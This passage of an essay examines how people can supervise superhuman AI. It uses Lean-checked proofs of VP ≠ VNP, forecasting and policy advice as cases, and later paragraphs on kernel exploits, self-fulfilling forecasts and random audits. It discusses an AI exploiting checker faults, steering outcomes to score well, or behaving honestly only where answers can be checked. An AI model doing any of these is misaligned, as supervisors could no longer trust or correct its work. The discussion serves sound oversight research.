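The other question, open since the late 1970s, is whether two classes of calculation, VP and VNP, are the same. Answering it means comparing two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ terms, but a shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. On 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that the permanent has no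 comparable shortcut, meaning that no method using only additions and multiplications can keep the number of steps within a fixed power of the table's size. In a later post, Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

No experiment could have established this. Anyone can try the new 3-SAT method on a few puzzles and check its answers, but there are infinitely many possible shortcuts for the permanent, and testing a million of them would prove nothing about the rest. A proof covers them all in a finite text that a person or a machine can check.

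### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

OpenAI's refutation and both VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. An author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's formal language. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms or an earlier step, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails.

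The kernel's result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it is. The kernel can also be far simpler than the author, as with proof-carrying code, so the gap in capability between them hardly matters here.

People still have to check that a theorem means what they think it means, because small conventions can change its meaning. In Lean, subtraction of whole numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Someone who forgot this might write a formula that looks right and get a valid proof of a different claim. For a result about computing time, a reader must also check how the author defined a step. If a program could multiply numbers of any length in one step, an enormous amount of work could count as a single step, and a hard problem would look easy. Lean would accept the proof, because the theorem would be true under that definition.

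People then have to check only the statement and its definitions, which is a much smaller job than checking the proof. These might fill a few pages while the proof runs to thousands of lines, and the statement needn't be longer for a cleverer author. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that specifying what people want will become a larger part of human work as AI takes on more tasks, and mathematicians who use Lean already work partly in this way.

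A hostile author might also look for a fault in the kernel that would let a false theorem pass as true. The usual protection is to keep the kernel small enough for people to inspect and to run the proof through an independently written checker as well. This may not be perfect, but to get a false theorem accepted, a system would have to find a fault that both checkers shared.

AI can also write proofs faster than anyone can read them. Genewein and colleagues mention one batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many of them written in Lean. Lean can check hundreds of proofs, but people still have to read the hundreds of statements being proved, and human referees have to check the manuscripts outside Lean in full.

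On 11 September 2026, before either result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using their subject. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and colleagues (2026) accept that AI can solve major problems. But they argue that mathematicians' goal is understanding, for which solving problems is only a proxy, and that racing to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. A problem is valuable partly for the ideas people develop while trying to solve it. If a machine produces the answer first and nobody learns anything from the proof, mathematics gains little even though the benchmark score rises.

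The complaint matters for control as well as for mathematics. No program can confirm that anyone understands a theorem, even if Lean has confirmed that it is true. People need some understanding to notice that a formal statement doesn't express the intended claim or to decide what to ask next. The simpler proofs that followed the 3-SAT result show that people can come to understand a result after it is proved. That took only days because the problem was famous and many experts set aside other work, which they won't do for every manuscript in a batch of hundreds.

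### Checked quickly, slowly or never

AI has gone further beyond people in mathematics than in forecasting, yet its mathematical work is easier to check. How well people can supervise a system evidently depends on the task as well as on how far the system's abilities exceed theirs.

| Work | How people find out whether it is right | When |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | A program checks the steps and a person reads the statement | Hours or days |
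| A forecast of an election | They wait for the result, and repeat this for many forecasts | Months or years |
| An argument meant to persuade | They can measure whether it worked, but its truth depends on the subject | Varies |
| Advice on which of two policies is better | They would need to know what the rejected policy would have done | Often never |

Forecasting skill is slow to measure even when each question closes within months, because it takes many questions to tell two good forecasters apart. In the spring comparison between bots and Pros, 99 questions gave a margin of error of about ±3.6 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so cutting it to ±1 point would take about 1,300. Nobody will have that many results for forecasts that look twenty years ahead, where a superintelligence's foresight would be most valuable.

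A powerful forecaster could also make its own predictions come true. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who points out that the surest way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. If investors all trusted an AI that forecast a bank's collapse, they would withdraw their money, which alone might cause the collapse, and the AI would get a perfect score for a forecast that might otherwise have been wrong.

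Advice is harder still, because people who ask a superintelligence what to do want to know what each option would cause, and only one option will ever happen. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the US economy will do worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues, in which case voting for the Democrats would have done no harm. An AI could try to separate cause from correlation by forecasting many combinations of circumstances, though nobody has shown how well this works. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a team of people but manageable for a machine.

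The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what the other option would have led to. This is a clever way to score the forecasts, but it works because Freeciv, like chess, can be replayed under the same rules. Success in the game would be evidence about forecasting real economies only if the same skills carried over.

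Some of the work people might give a superintelligence resembles mathematics, such as designing a computer chip together with a proof that its arithmetic is correct, or writing software that satisfies a precise specification. Designing a medicine is more like forecasting, since a trial will show whether the medicine works, but only after some years. Decisions about whether to fight a war, how to regulate banks or how to train the next AI system are mostly like Alexander's question about the election. These decisions would also give a system the most power, and a perfect record in Lean would be little evidence of how well it made them.

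Governments already take advice from economists and generals that nobody can check. They cope by listening to rival advisers, trusting those with good records on related questions, and choosing policies they can reverse. Listening to rivals becomes less reliable when the adviser is an AI that can argue for any position better than a champion debater. A good record on related questions may also be misleading if the AI can distinguish the answers people can check from those they can't.

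Supervisors could secretly investigate 5 per cent of a system's answers, spending whatever that takes, without the system being able to tell which. If it gives 50 dishonest answers, the chance that they catch at least one is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92 per cent. This would extend supervision to answers that are slow or expensive to check, provided that the investigation can finish before a bad answer does harm. It can't cover questions that no investigation would settle, and a capable system may be able to tell which those are.
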